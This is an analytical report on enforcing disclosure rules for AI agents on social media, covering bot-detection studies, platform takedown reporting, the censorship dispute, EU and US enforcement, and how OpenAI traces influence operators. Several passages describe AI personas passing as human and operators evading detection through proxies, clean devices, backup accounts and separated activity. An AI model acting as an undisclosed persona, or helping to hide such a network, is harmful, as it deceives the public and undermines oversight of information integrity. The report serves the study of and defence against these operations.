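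Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, looked for coordinated "puppets" among 174,458 Moltbook agents. They flagged 66.1% of them for showing at least one of four signs:

| Sign | Agents flagged |
|---|---|
| Extremely high number of posts | 410 |
| Bursts of at least three posts less than a second apart | 98,504 |
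| Nearly identical posts | 80,960 |
| More than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds | 27 |

Nearly all the flags came from bursts and repetition. Both would be good evidence of automation on a network of humans, but automation is the norm on Moltbook. An agent can also post in bursts or repeat itself without coordinating with anyone. Only 27 agents showed the most direct sign of coordination. Requiring two signs reduced the flagged share to 37.0%, and only 32 agents showed three.

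Lu and colleagues checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. But they had no independent record of who controlled the accounts, so their check doesn't establish that two-thirds of Moltbook's agents were coordinated puppets. Li found better evidence of coordination in four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments collected. When these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

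Even an agent that posts by itself may express its owner's views. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, an arrangement it calls "delegated agency". People could also post directly through agent accounts on Moltbook, so an "AI agent" label there could be false. Readers couldn't tell from even an accurate label whose opinions the agent was promoting.

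### Organised people on Persian Twitter

On ordinary networks, researchers can make the opposite mistake and attribute human activity to bots. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, studied attempts on Twitter to suppress the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in Iran in September 2022. Five researchers examined the profiles and posts of 1,388 pro-regime accounts and judged that 84% were probably not part of an inauthentic coordinated campaign. They classed 18% as suspicious, meaning they seemed to be trying to infiltrate the opposition, and only 4% as fake.

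The researchers nevertheless thought that much of the activity was organised. Many users asked others to recite the same religious blessing but phrased the request in their own words. A detector that looks for shared themes could flag these users as a swarm of AI agents, although many posted under their real names. An AI disclosure rule would not address the insults and threats these users directed at protesters.

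The study shows that many of the campaign's most visible participants were probably real people. But it covered only tweets that had received more than 1,000 likes in a day. Bots with small audiences would rarely have appeared in that sample, so bots may still have been common on Persian Twitter as a whole.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms shouldn't use their detectors to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* likewise recommends sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. It warns that a detector that learns from its own flags can repeat its mistakes and suppress legitimate minority voices.

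Warning account owners before penalizing them lets honest owners explain a misunderstanding, but also alerts hostile ones. A platform could reasonably warn the owner of a single suspected AI agent but suspend a clearly deceptive network without warning.

A platform's reasons for a suspension have to be specific enough for the user to respond to. If X told the shopkeeper only that it had detected "suspicious activity", she would have to guess what she had done, but if it said that software had published all her recent posts, she could explain that she uses a scheduling tool. Detailed reasons also help operators evade detection, so a platform might disclose the type of evidence but not the exact threshold.

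If half of the 990,000 wrongly flagged owners appealed and each case took ten minutes, human reviewers would need 82,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 40 full-time staff. Operators of real agents would also appeal, adding to that work. The 495,000 owners who did not appeal would remain wrongly penalised. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewing the wrongly flagged owners' appeals would take 8,250 hours, so a platform that spends more on accurate detection can save much of the cost of handling appeals.

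### Anonymous speakers

An appeal can be dangerous for someone who needs to stay anonymous, because the easiest way to show that you are not an AI is to provide your face, phone number or identity document. Kermani and colleagues found users threatening protesters with death, torture and kidnapping, so an Iranian protester might reasonably prefer to lose her account than identify herself. A disclosure rule could therefore silence anonymous people even if it applied only to AI.

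Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that a label is milder than a suspension. Like demotion, it leaves the account online, and the platform can remove a mistaken label. An "AI" label also need not name the operator, although some rules ask for that too.

A platform can justify labeling an account on weaker evidence than suspending it, because a mistaken label does less harm. Suppose that wrongly suspending a person is nine times as harmful as leaving an undisclosed agent active. Suspending flagged accounts then does more good than harm only if over 90% of the flags are right. If a mistaken label is as harmful as a missing one, labeling flagged accounts does more good than harm when over 50% of the flags are right. The detector in the original example, with 48% of its flags right, meets neither standard. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would meet both, though only barely for suspension.

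A false label can still seriously harm some people. If a protester describes a police beating and the platform labels her an AI, readers may conclude that the beating never happened. Platforms can reduce this risk by limiting the label to what they know. If the only evidence is that software published her posts, the label "posts automatically" would be accurate, and she could accept it without proving who she is.

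## Platforms as enforcers, and the researchers who tip them off

How accurately a platform can label an account depends on the information it has about that account, and platforms have far more than anyone else. DiResta lists signals that outside researchers can't see: internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. These records can link accounts that have nothing publicly in common.

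Skilled operators try to leave few such links. Meta described an Iranian network that used proxy servers and "clean devices" to avoid overlaps between its accounts, and another that gave each of its invented brands separate operators and devices. Meta still found both networks. But DiResta points out that technical signals may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

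Platforms can also act without asking a court, and almost immediately when they know what to look for and want to stop it. Meta's automated systems, for example, typically block advertisements by the Russian Doppelganger campaign before anyone sees them.

### Reasons to hold back

Suspending fake accounts lowers a platform's own user count. In the earlier example of a network with 100 million accounts, suspending a million undisclosed agents would erase the gains from a quarter of 1% growth. The agents also keep real people on the site by arguing with them. Platforms profit from this engagement, according to *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst based on the *Science* article about swarms. Pressure from advertisers favors suspension, because they pay to reach people, not software.

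Influence operations spend too little on advertising to matter much to Meta. The five networks with figures in its August report spent about $56,900 in total. Scam advertising is a much bigger business. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta is evidently willing to give up some advertising income, but the figure doesn't show how much it earns from the scams it misses.

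Investigating accounts takes a lot of staff time. In February 2025 several specialist teams at Meta spent two weeks removing about 4,300 accounts, pages and groups linked to one terrorist organisation. At that pace, removing a million accounts would take nearly nine years, so a platform has to automate most of the work and accept more mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that about one in ten content removals was wrong, and a company that wants to lower that share can remove less.

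Political pressure pushed platforms to act against fake accounts after 2016, but made the same work risky after 2022. Being open about enforcement can also attract blame. When Facebook and Twitter banned accounts connected with Turning Point USA, a conservative group, critics asked why they hadn't acted sooner. Google never disclosed whether it had looked for related activity, and it escaped criticism.

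The platforms' own AI products create a newer conflict of interest. If X enforced a disclosure rule strictly, it would have to apply the rule to companies that run automated accounts through its interface, so it has a commercial reason to define "undisclosed agent" narrowly. It also has a reason to drive out unauthorised agents that compete with authorised ones.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these motives decided a particular case. They can see that a platform has stopped announcing takedowns, but not whether it did so to save money, avoid a political fight or protect its user count.

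### How the sharing of leads worked

For about five years, platforms exchanged leads on fake accounts with each other and also took them from journalists, security firms and governments. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) traces this cooperation to 2017, when Facebook gave Twitter a list of roughly 450 accounts from its investigation of Russian interference. Twitter found that 22 of them had counterparts on its own service. A platform that received a lead was supposed to check it against its own records before acting.

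After a takedown, platforms often gave outside researchers the data. Stanford's Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. The researchers could follow an operation across several services and checked whether anyone had paid attention to it.

On 26 October 2022, for example, Twitter released the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. When the observatory and the DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November, Twitter's head of trust and safety promoted it, and Musk reposted his message.

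Governments gave platforms useful leads but were not neutral sources. François and douek describe how French officials sent Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa while people associated with the French military were running a covert network there. Facebook took down that network as well. Because such tips are informal, platforms don't count them in their reports on legal demands from governments.

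### The censorship dispute

The dispute that damaged this system was mainly about a separate project, the Election Integrity Partnership, which the observatory led in 2020. This group of four research organisations tracked rumours about the US election and reported some posts to platforms. That meant judging what posts said, whereas most takedowns depend on how accounts behave.

According to Poynter (2022), four Stanford students interning at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, came up with the idea for the partnership, which was set up in consultation with the agency. The partnership accepted tips from the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda.

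Critics concluded that officials were using researchers to do what the US Constitution barred them from doing themselves. RealClearInvestigations' *Documents shed new light on feds collusion with private actors* (2023) quotes DiResta's remark about "very real First Amendment questions" over a government role. Citing records from House investigators that cover thousands of tweets and Facebook posts, it argues that the partnership gave the Department of Homeland Security "an avenue to surreptitiously censor speech". The newsletter Public also alleges that the Stanford group showed bias by singling out Republicans for claims of election fraud when Democrats had made similar ones. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the State Department, published documents that she said proved "censorship-by-proxy".

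In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) answers the charge of censorship mainly with figures. The partnership handled 639 cases, and the GEC submitted 15 tips, 13 of which named a foreign state outlet or proxy. Researchers raised nine of them with platforms. Across the whole project, platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the web addresses reported to them, labelled 21% and removed 13%. Most removals were of phishing and fake official accounts. DiResta helped lead the partnership and was a defendant in a lawsuit over it, so she is not a neutral source, but the partnership published these totals in 2021, before the dispute began.

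The numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that platforms obeyed official orders. But platforms still acted on about a third of what the partnership reported, and some of that was political speech by Americans. The totals also don't show whether the researchers treated similar claims by the two parties the same way. DiResta says most attempts to discredit the election came from President Trump and his circle, so an imbalance could have arisen without bias, but only a comparison of matched cases would settle whether it did.

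The courts haven't settled whether government agencies were right to take part in the researchers' projects. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, reports that a judge dismissed the main lawsuit against the researchers on 1 July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they couldn't show that the project had harmed them. An appeals court had earlier removed the State Department from an injunction after finding "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. Both rulings concern only these particular projects. Marcetic (2023), in *What Were the Twitter Files?*, accepts that Matt Taibbi, the journalist best known for alleging censorship, made serious errors, but says his critics ignored the FBI's role.

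Reports of undisclosed AI agents should be easier to defend, because the sender doesn't have to claim that a post is false. But they could still be partisan. A group that examined only accounts that support one party would find undisclosed agents only on that side, even if every report was correct.

### Collapse and partial return

Within months of Musk's purchase, cooperation between platforms and researchers had become politically toxic. DiResta cites a Washington Post report from early 2024 that X had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks. The observatory then found that accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. X could have found those accounts in Meta's published findings, without better detection.

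Federal agencies also pulled back from their partnerships with technology companies under pressure from Republicans in the House and in state governments, according to Lawfare. They resumed contact with platforms before the 2024 election but remained wary of rumours that began inside the United States. Congress later dismantled the GEC, and the Stanford observatory closed after investigations and lawsuits that had cost the university more than a million dollars.

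The exchange of leads between companies survived better. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says that Meta began one investigation after a tip from Google's threat analysts. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that the company passed its findings about a Russian network to OpenAI, which then found and removed the network's activity on its own services.

In August 2026, X announced a takedown of Chinese accounts, its first public takedown of this kind in years. Rogers praised it as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that Twitter and Stanford used to do exactly this, and noted that a State Department contractor had just advertised for someone to map bot networks and work with academics.

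Twitter used to publish the posts of the accounts it removed, whereas X released little more than totals. Politicians soon spoke as if all 200,000 accounts in the bot farm had campaigned against data centres. Darren Linvill of Clemson University had to reconstruct some of the accounts' activity himself to judge its audience.

### What public reports leave out

François and douek call the origins of takedown reports accidental. Before the 2016 election, platforms generally had no clear rules against influence operations and no team in charge of stopping them. In its first paper on the subject, in April 2017, Facebook only hinted at Russian involvement, in a roundabout sentence. Platforms disclosed more as Congress pressed them to, with Google publishing its findings the day before a hearing.

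A Russian operation used very similar methods against the French election of 2017, but French lawmakers didn't press the companies in the same way, and no platform has published detailed information about it. How much the platforms disclosed depended more on who asked than on what had happened.

Platforms' early practice of notifying users who had engaged with fake accounts would suit a disclosure rule well. Twitter notified about 1.4 million people who might have engaged with the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and Tumblr emailed affected users the names of the accounts. Platforms soon dropped the practice without explaining why. A platform that suspended "Laura Bennett" after a week could tell the people the account had replied to that they had been arguing with an AI. The notice would come too late to satisfy the European rule, but it would be better than none.

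The regular reports that followed aren't comparable. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. Twitter's public archive covered only operations it could attribute to a state, so it omitted a domestic network that Facebook had disclosed, which was linked to Roger Stone, an associate of President Trump. Facebook's reports omitted Spamouflage, the Chinese campaign, which appeared in Google's and Twitter's.

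François and douek are most concerned about how platforms categorize fake accounts. If a platform classifies a group of accounts as an influence operation, it is expected to describe the case in detail. If it classifies the same accounts as spam, it only adds them to a total of millions. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny by calling a case spam, or look vigilant by calling it an influence operation. TikTok's decision to treat 304 accounts with pro-Trump avatars as spam may have been correct, but it meant TikTok had no influence operation to report.

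Because nobody knows how many operations go unreported, the number that platforms report can't show whether they are becoming more common. If a platform reports 20 campaigns one year and 40 the next, there may have been more to find, it may have become better at finding them, or it may have started counting cases it used to call spam. Reports on the enforcement of AI disclosure rules would have the same weakness unless platforms also said how many accounts they had examined and which rules they had applied.

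### What the platforms publish now

Among such reports from the four largest publishers, Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), which covers YouTube, lists the most cases but gives the least detail about each. It has about 160 entries of a sentence or two, most of which give the number of channels, the language and whom the content supported or criticised. Chinese-linked networks alone account for more than 9,000 channels. Three entries concern operations linked to the United States, one of which used 157 channels to support an American political party. In 2021 François and douek found none of Facebook's American cases in Google's bulletins, so Google seems to have become more willing to report domestic operations.

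Meta publishes fewer cases in much more detail. It also gives vetted researchers an archive of formerly public posts from the networks it removes, and publishes technical indicators that other companies can use in their searches. TikTok, which the NATO StratCom COE considered the most open of the platforms it tested, has published a separate report on covert influence operations since 2024. When it announced the report, TikTok (2024) said it had disrupted 15 operations with 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year, and promised information about networks that tried to return. TikTok (2025) described the disclosures as monthly.

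| Platform | How often | What it publishes about an operation | Time to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Twice a year | Accounts, followers, advertising, methods, origin and sometimes how Meta found it | No |
| YouTube | Quarterly | Channels, language, political stance and sometimes origin | No |
| TikTok | Monthly | Operations, accounts and attempts to return | Not mentioned in its announcements |
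| X | Occasional announcements | Total accounts and suspected countries | No |

The closest substitute is the share of violations that a platform removes "proactively", meaning before anyone reports them. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, TikTok put this at more than 98% for videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules in the second half of 2025. The figure does not measure how quickly TikTok found the videos. If a platform removes a fake account after three years and nobody has reported it, the removal counts as proactive. That makes the measure especially misleading for AI agents that pass as human. No user raised the possibility of AI in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, so Reddit could have removed those accounts at any time and still scored 100%.

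Platforms could publish time to suspension without much extra work, because they know when each account opened, when it first posted and when they suspended it. They could give a median for each operation and list the longest-lived accounts separately. Operators would learn little from this, since they can already see when their own accounts disappear.

### Where the tips come from

Outsiders tend to start the cases where anyone can see the evidence. Among the 2026 cases, repeated captions and faces exposed the pro-Trump avatars and the AI commentators on YouTube, but Meta's own investigators had to find the Iran-linked accounts, whose operators hid behind proxies.

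The platforms' credits suggest that outside tips are rare. Google acknowledges tips in only three entries in its bulletin, two from the DFRLab and one from Meta. All three entries concern websites that Google barred from Google News and its Discover feed. It credits no tips for removals of YouTube channels. Meta says how it found four of the nine networks in its main case studies, three through internal investigations and one through a tip from OpenAI.

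These credits probably understate what outsiders contribute. A platform may act on a newspaper article without mentioning it, or remove the accounts as spam and so leave them out of its reports on influence operations. Meta noted in its August report that GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, was the first to point out a fictitious research institute in one Russian network, but didn't say whether this prompted the takedown. TikTok says that its teams use leads from external sources and sometimes hire intelligence companies, but gives no numbers.

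Outsiders also help platforms correct mistakes. When Twitter moved 228 accounts from its Russian list to its Venezuelan one, its head of site integrity credited an independent researcher with spotting the inconsistency. The researcher could spot it only because Twitter had published more than a total.

This research depends on data that platforms can withdraw. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) gives three examples. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023, X ended free academic access to its programming interface and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, contrasts this with the EU, where the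 Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to public and private data.

Research on suspensions has continued, but large studies have become harder to do. At the prices X later charged for data, few universities could repeat the study by Pierri and colleagues, which drew on hundreds of millions of tweets. Researchers need such broad samples even more for AI agents than for crude bots, because an agent that varies its wording may stand out only when they compare its targets with those of thousands of other accounts.

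Planting accounts requires no special access, but it doesn't find real operators' accounts, so it can replace only part of what researchers used to supply. Marcus and colleagues want laws to guarantee access for vetted researchers. They also want a network of independent groups that would publish evidence of coordinated swarms without judging whether the swarms' claims were true.

### Ability and willingness

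Several cases support the optimistic view that platforms enforce their rules when they want to. Twitter built a system for exposing state-backed networks within about two years of being caught unprepared. X removed tens of thousands of chatbot accounts in one campaign. VKontakte removed almost none of the purchased accounts in one NATO test and nearly all of them in the next. Changes this large and sudden suggest that priorities matter at least as much as technology.

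But nearly all of this evidence concerns accounts that were numerous, repetitive or linked. Greater willingness would therefore help most with the easier cases, including operators who would add a label if asked, and much less with a lone agent such as "Laura Bennett".

A pessimist can cite the same changes as proof that voluntary enforcement is too unsteady to support a law, though some platforms have been steadier than others. Google still publishes its quarterly bulletin six years after starting it, and Meta has kept reporting, though less often. The important exception is X, which inherited Twitter's records, terms of service and experience but still let accounts stay active after another company had exposed them.

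For a legal rule, the pessimistic argument is stronger, because a duty to disclose applies to every operator all the time, while a voluntary programme can be useful even if it works only in some years and on some platforms. Almost four years, including a presidential election, passed between Twitter's last release of data on influence networks and X's first announcement of a takedown.

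## Regulators, courts and AI developers as enforcers

If a platform stops enforcing its rules, as X largely did with state-backed networks for almost four years, someone else must enforce a disclosure rule. Prosecutors and regulators can impose penalties a platform can't, but they see little of what happens on a social network. AI developers can read what their customers ask a model to write, which may be the best evidence about an AI agent, but they can only stop serving the operator and tell others what they found.

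### California's prosecutors

California's SB 1001 specifies no penalty. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), published by the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, warned that it was also unclear how the law would fit into civil or criminal litigation. The usual answer is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The law firm Perkins Coie says the Attorney General can use that law to seek up to $2,500 per violation and court orders against the operator.

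The law firm Perkins Coie says SB 1001 creates no private right of action, while AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, says private citizens can seek injunctions and restitution. They can both be right, because the Unfair Competition Law lets people sue if an unlawful practice has cost them money or property. A customer who bought a useless supplement from an undisclosed bot could sue to get her money back. A voter whom a bot misled about a ballot measure would have to persuade a prosecutor to act, because he has lost no money or property.

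The prosecutor might struggle too, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices. A marketing firm that runs bots for a campaign is plainly in business, but a group of volunteers may not be. If the law did apply, a court that counted each reply as a violation could impose up to $700,000 for one week of activity by "Laura Bennett", who sends 280 replies a week. SB 1001 doesn't settle whether the violation is the reply, the person misled or the whole account.

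There seems to have been no public enforcement case under California's SB 1001 since it took effect in July 2019. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published in August 2026, mentions the law and several federal actions against bot operators, but no case under a state bot law. Prosecutors may have sent warning letters or settled quietly, and some companies will have labelled their bots voluntarily. But prosecutors have plenty of easier cases to bring, because SB 1001 requires them to prove intent, deception about content and a commercial or electoral purpose, and then to rely on another statute for the penalty.

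AB 410, the failed bill to widen the law, would have removed some of this difficulty, because prosecutors wouldn't have had to treat political argument as a business practice. According to the California Legislature's digest, it would have let the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys or prosecutors bring civil actions. The penalty would have been $1,000 per violation, lower than the $2,500 available now.

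### National authorities in Europe

Each EU country designates market surveillance authorities, which are the main enforcers of Article 50 of the AI Act. Authorities of this kind also check whether toys and machinery meet European rules. Under the AI Act, they can demand documents from a provider and test its system, and anyone who thinks a system breaks the Act can complain to them.

An official can easily test a known agent by asking whether it is an AI, and under the Commission's guidelines it must answer truthfully. Finding a covert agent is much harder, because the AI Act does not let these authorities see a platform's logins or posting software. They would depend on complaints, journalists or the platform itself.

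The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which developers build into many products, and can fine their providers. The duties it enforces against these providers mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks. They don't include labelling social media accounts. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can supervise the system as well. It could therefore examine a finished agent that the campaign group rented from OpenAI, but if the group built its own agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority would handle the case, probably in a country where people had encountered the agent.

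No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 in the four months since it took effect. It is too early to judge the article, since the Commission took nearly two years to issue its first fine under the EU's main law on platforms.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms rather than the operators of fake accounts. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how people could abuse its service, including through fake and automated accounts, and take reasonable measures against the risks. The Commission enforces these duties directly, and can demand internal documents and data and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

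A regulator can therefore act under the Digital Services Act without proving that any particular account is an AI agent. The Commission would have to show that X had a serious problem with undisclosed agents and had done too little about it. Planted accounts like those in the NATO StratCom experiment could supply some of the evidence. To penalise the operator of "Laura Bennett" under Article 50, by contrast, an authority would have to show that an AI agent ran that account.

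The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. It found that the blue checkmark misled users, that X's advertising archive was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The checkmark finding is the closest to a disclosure case. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the Commission's objection that "anyone can pay to obtain the 'verified' status" without X meaningfully checking who is behind the account. The operator of an AI agent could therefore buy the badge too.

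The European Commission fined X for the platform's own misleading label, not for failing to find fake accounts. According to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*, the investigation had also covered X's measures against the manipulation of information, but the decision did not address them.

The case, which the Commission opened on 18 December 2023, has also been slow. After the fine, X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to address the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X reportedly submitted its checkmark proposals on time, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. In July, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that it had approved the plan for advertisements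 and researchers' data. It did so even though the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may have to wait until January 2027, three years after the case began, for data that could help them find AI agents. Musk is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join that attempt, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

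A newer case comes closer to requiring a platform to detect automated accounts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts created to post such advertisements in bulk, "often in an automated way". Meta can still contest the finding, and the Commission has not yet decided on a fine.

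The Commission concluded that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had failed to learn from four annual assessments in which the risk hardly changed. Meta made 159 million removals in 2025, but the Commission was not persuaded that the company's measures were adequate. A platform that cited 42,000 suspensions to defend its record on AI agents could face the same response.

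The comparison has limits. Scam victims lose money, and advertisers leave a payment trail, so the Commission could suggest that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. An agent that argues about housing on a free account leaves no payment trail, and its harm is harder to show.

The Commission has addressed political bots more directly in an investigation of TikTok. It opened the investigation after the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, when Romanian authorities reported disinformation campaigns and the use of bots. In October 2026 it was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Any decision will therefore come about two years after the vote, too late to help the voters the bots targeted.

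### Federal courts in the United States

American prosecutors have acted against political bots by investigating the infrastructure behind them. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm on X whose AI-generated personas included "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", presented as ordinary Americans with pro-Russian views. With court approval, investigators searched 968 social media accounts and seized two internet domains the operators had used to register accounts. X then suspended the bot accounts named in the court documents for breaking its terms of service.

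The court hadn't ordered X to suspend the accounts, so the legal process served mainly as an unusually well-documented tip. X had largely stopped exchanging leads with other companies, but it still acted on a list of accounts from prosecutors with a warrant.

The Regulatory Review notes that the Justice Department has pursued foreign bot operations under an international economic sanctions law and money-laundering statutes. The alleged offences in this case were using and paying for American domain names on behalf of Russia's security service, so the case didn't depend on any duty to disclose a bot. An American campaign group that registered a domain for "Laura Bennett" would not commit these offences, however many people it misled.

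The Regulatory Review calls the disruption "a rare win" but argues that such enforcement is reactive and case by case, leaving most of the infrastructure of AI-driven campaigns in place. That criticism is fair, because a prosecutor can spend months on one bot farm while its developers sell the same software to another customer. The article also rules out the Federal Election Commission as a substitute, because its authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments or private firms abroad.

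The article's second argument is that disclosure laws designed for crude spam bots offer limited protection against AI systems that can evade detection. This is right about enforcement, but the wording of SB 1001 covers fluent agents too. Anyone could see that a crude bot was automated, but a prosecutor may need records from a platform or an AI developer to prove that "Laura Bennett" is. Prosecutors can subpoena such records, but only after they have become suspicious.

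Federal policy could weaken the state laws further. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review counts bot disclosure laws among the task force's targets. SB 1001 would be hard to challenge as an AI law because it applies to any automated account and never mentions AI. The US Constitution's protection of anonymous political speech is probably a greater threat to a broad disclosure law. SB 1001's narrow conditions make it hard to enforce, but they may also help it survive a court challenge.

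### Operators abroad

Many of the operators who would most want to evade a disclosure rule live where its enforcers can't reach them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concludes that the people behind the posts about data centres probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. A Californian court could order that company to pay a penalty, but the penalty would be hard to collect unless the company had assets in the United States.

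European authorities have a similar problem. The AI Act can apply to a provider anywhere in the world if its system is used in the EU. It requires foreign providers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but not providers whose systems are subject only to the transparency duties in Article 50. An authority could therefore find that a covert agent broke the rules but have nobody to send the decision to.

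A prosecutor may be able to reach the local employees of a foreign influence operation, but they may not be the right people to punish. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's staff apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who employed them. The operators seem to have directed them through an invented manager called "Mia Clark". A prosecutor who pursued the center would have found only people whom the Russians had also deceived.

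Enforcers can still act against whatever the operator uses in the enforcers' own country. The Justice Department seized the domain names, a platform can suspend the accounts, and an AI developer can cut off access to its model.

### How OpenAI finds operators

OpenAI (2025) says its investigators look for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A request for a comic strip about electricity prices proves nothing on its own, but the accounts that OpenAI banned in the data-centre case showed a pattern. They sent their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They repeatedly asked for comments in the voices of Americans from different backgrounds, and those comments then appeared on X.

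The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about keeping fake accounts running on Facebook. The reports described giving personas a believable daily life, creating backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The operators asked for code to automate logins across several networks. OpenAI could read all this in the operators' own words, whereas Facebook's investigators would have had to infer it from the accounts' behaviour.

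A second Chinese group described its accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. It told ChatGPT to leave China's leader, Xi Jinping, out of cartoons about tariffs and show only President Trump. OpenAI found that X accounts posting this group's material had interacted with others that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. X had already suspended the accounts linking the two sets, independently of OpenAI, so in this case OpenAI did more to explain the activity than to detect it.

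Investigators can also uncover a wider operation by starting from a few posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated comments promoting the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta later removed from its own services. The comments led investigators to a website that OpenAI's models hadn't written, where 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copied from elsewhere. They also found Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had used ChatGPT to make logos for some of them. Banning the operators' ChatGPT accounts removed a small part of the operation, but the activity on those accounts had exposed much of the rest.

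The operation behind the Social Research Center left even less AI content for a platform to find. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them generate material for the campaign itself. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit in these reports for events they had nothing to do with, so a developer can't treat the contents of a prompt as fact.

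| Evidence | Platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | No | Yes |
| Unpublished drafts and work reports | No | If the operator used the model for them |
| The same operator's work for other networks | Rarely | Often |
| Logins and devices behind a social media account | Yes | No |
| Audience of a post | Yes | Only what is public |
| Whether a person approved a post | Sometimes | Sometimes |

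The campaign group's instructions to its model could be decisive under a disclosure rule. If the group had told the model never to admit that "Laura Bennett" was an AI, that instruction would be strong evidence of intent to mislead. The developer's records might also show that the model's text appeared on X unchanged a few seconds after it was generated, too soon for a person to have reviewed it.

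### What a ban achieves

An AI developer can ban a customer without proving deception. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so strong evidence of the operators' location was enough to justify closing their accounts. Bans can follow quickly once investigators are sure, but OpenAI doesn't say how long operators typically use its models before that. The Iranian operation it reported in October used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles. The first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), so the operation lasted at least 15 months.

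That case also shows how a developer's evidence and a platform's can support each other. X's public location data connected one of the invented journalists, supposedly an American, to an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's data placed him in Iran. Both accounts appeared to be suspended by the time OpenAI published its report. OpenAI said it had shared information on both October operations with the authorities.

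An operator banned by one AI company can turn to another. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation had returned. By then its operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

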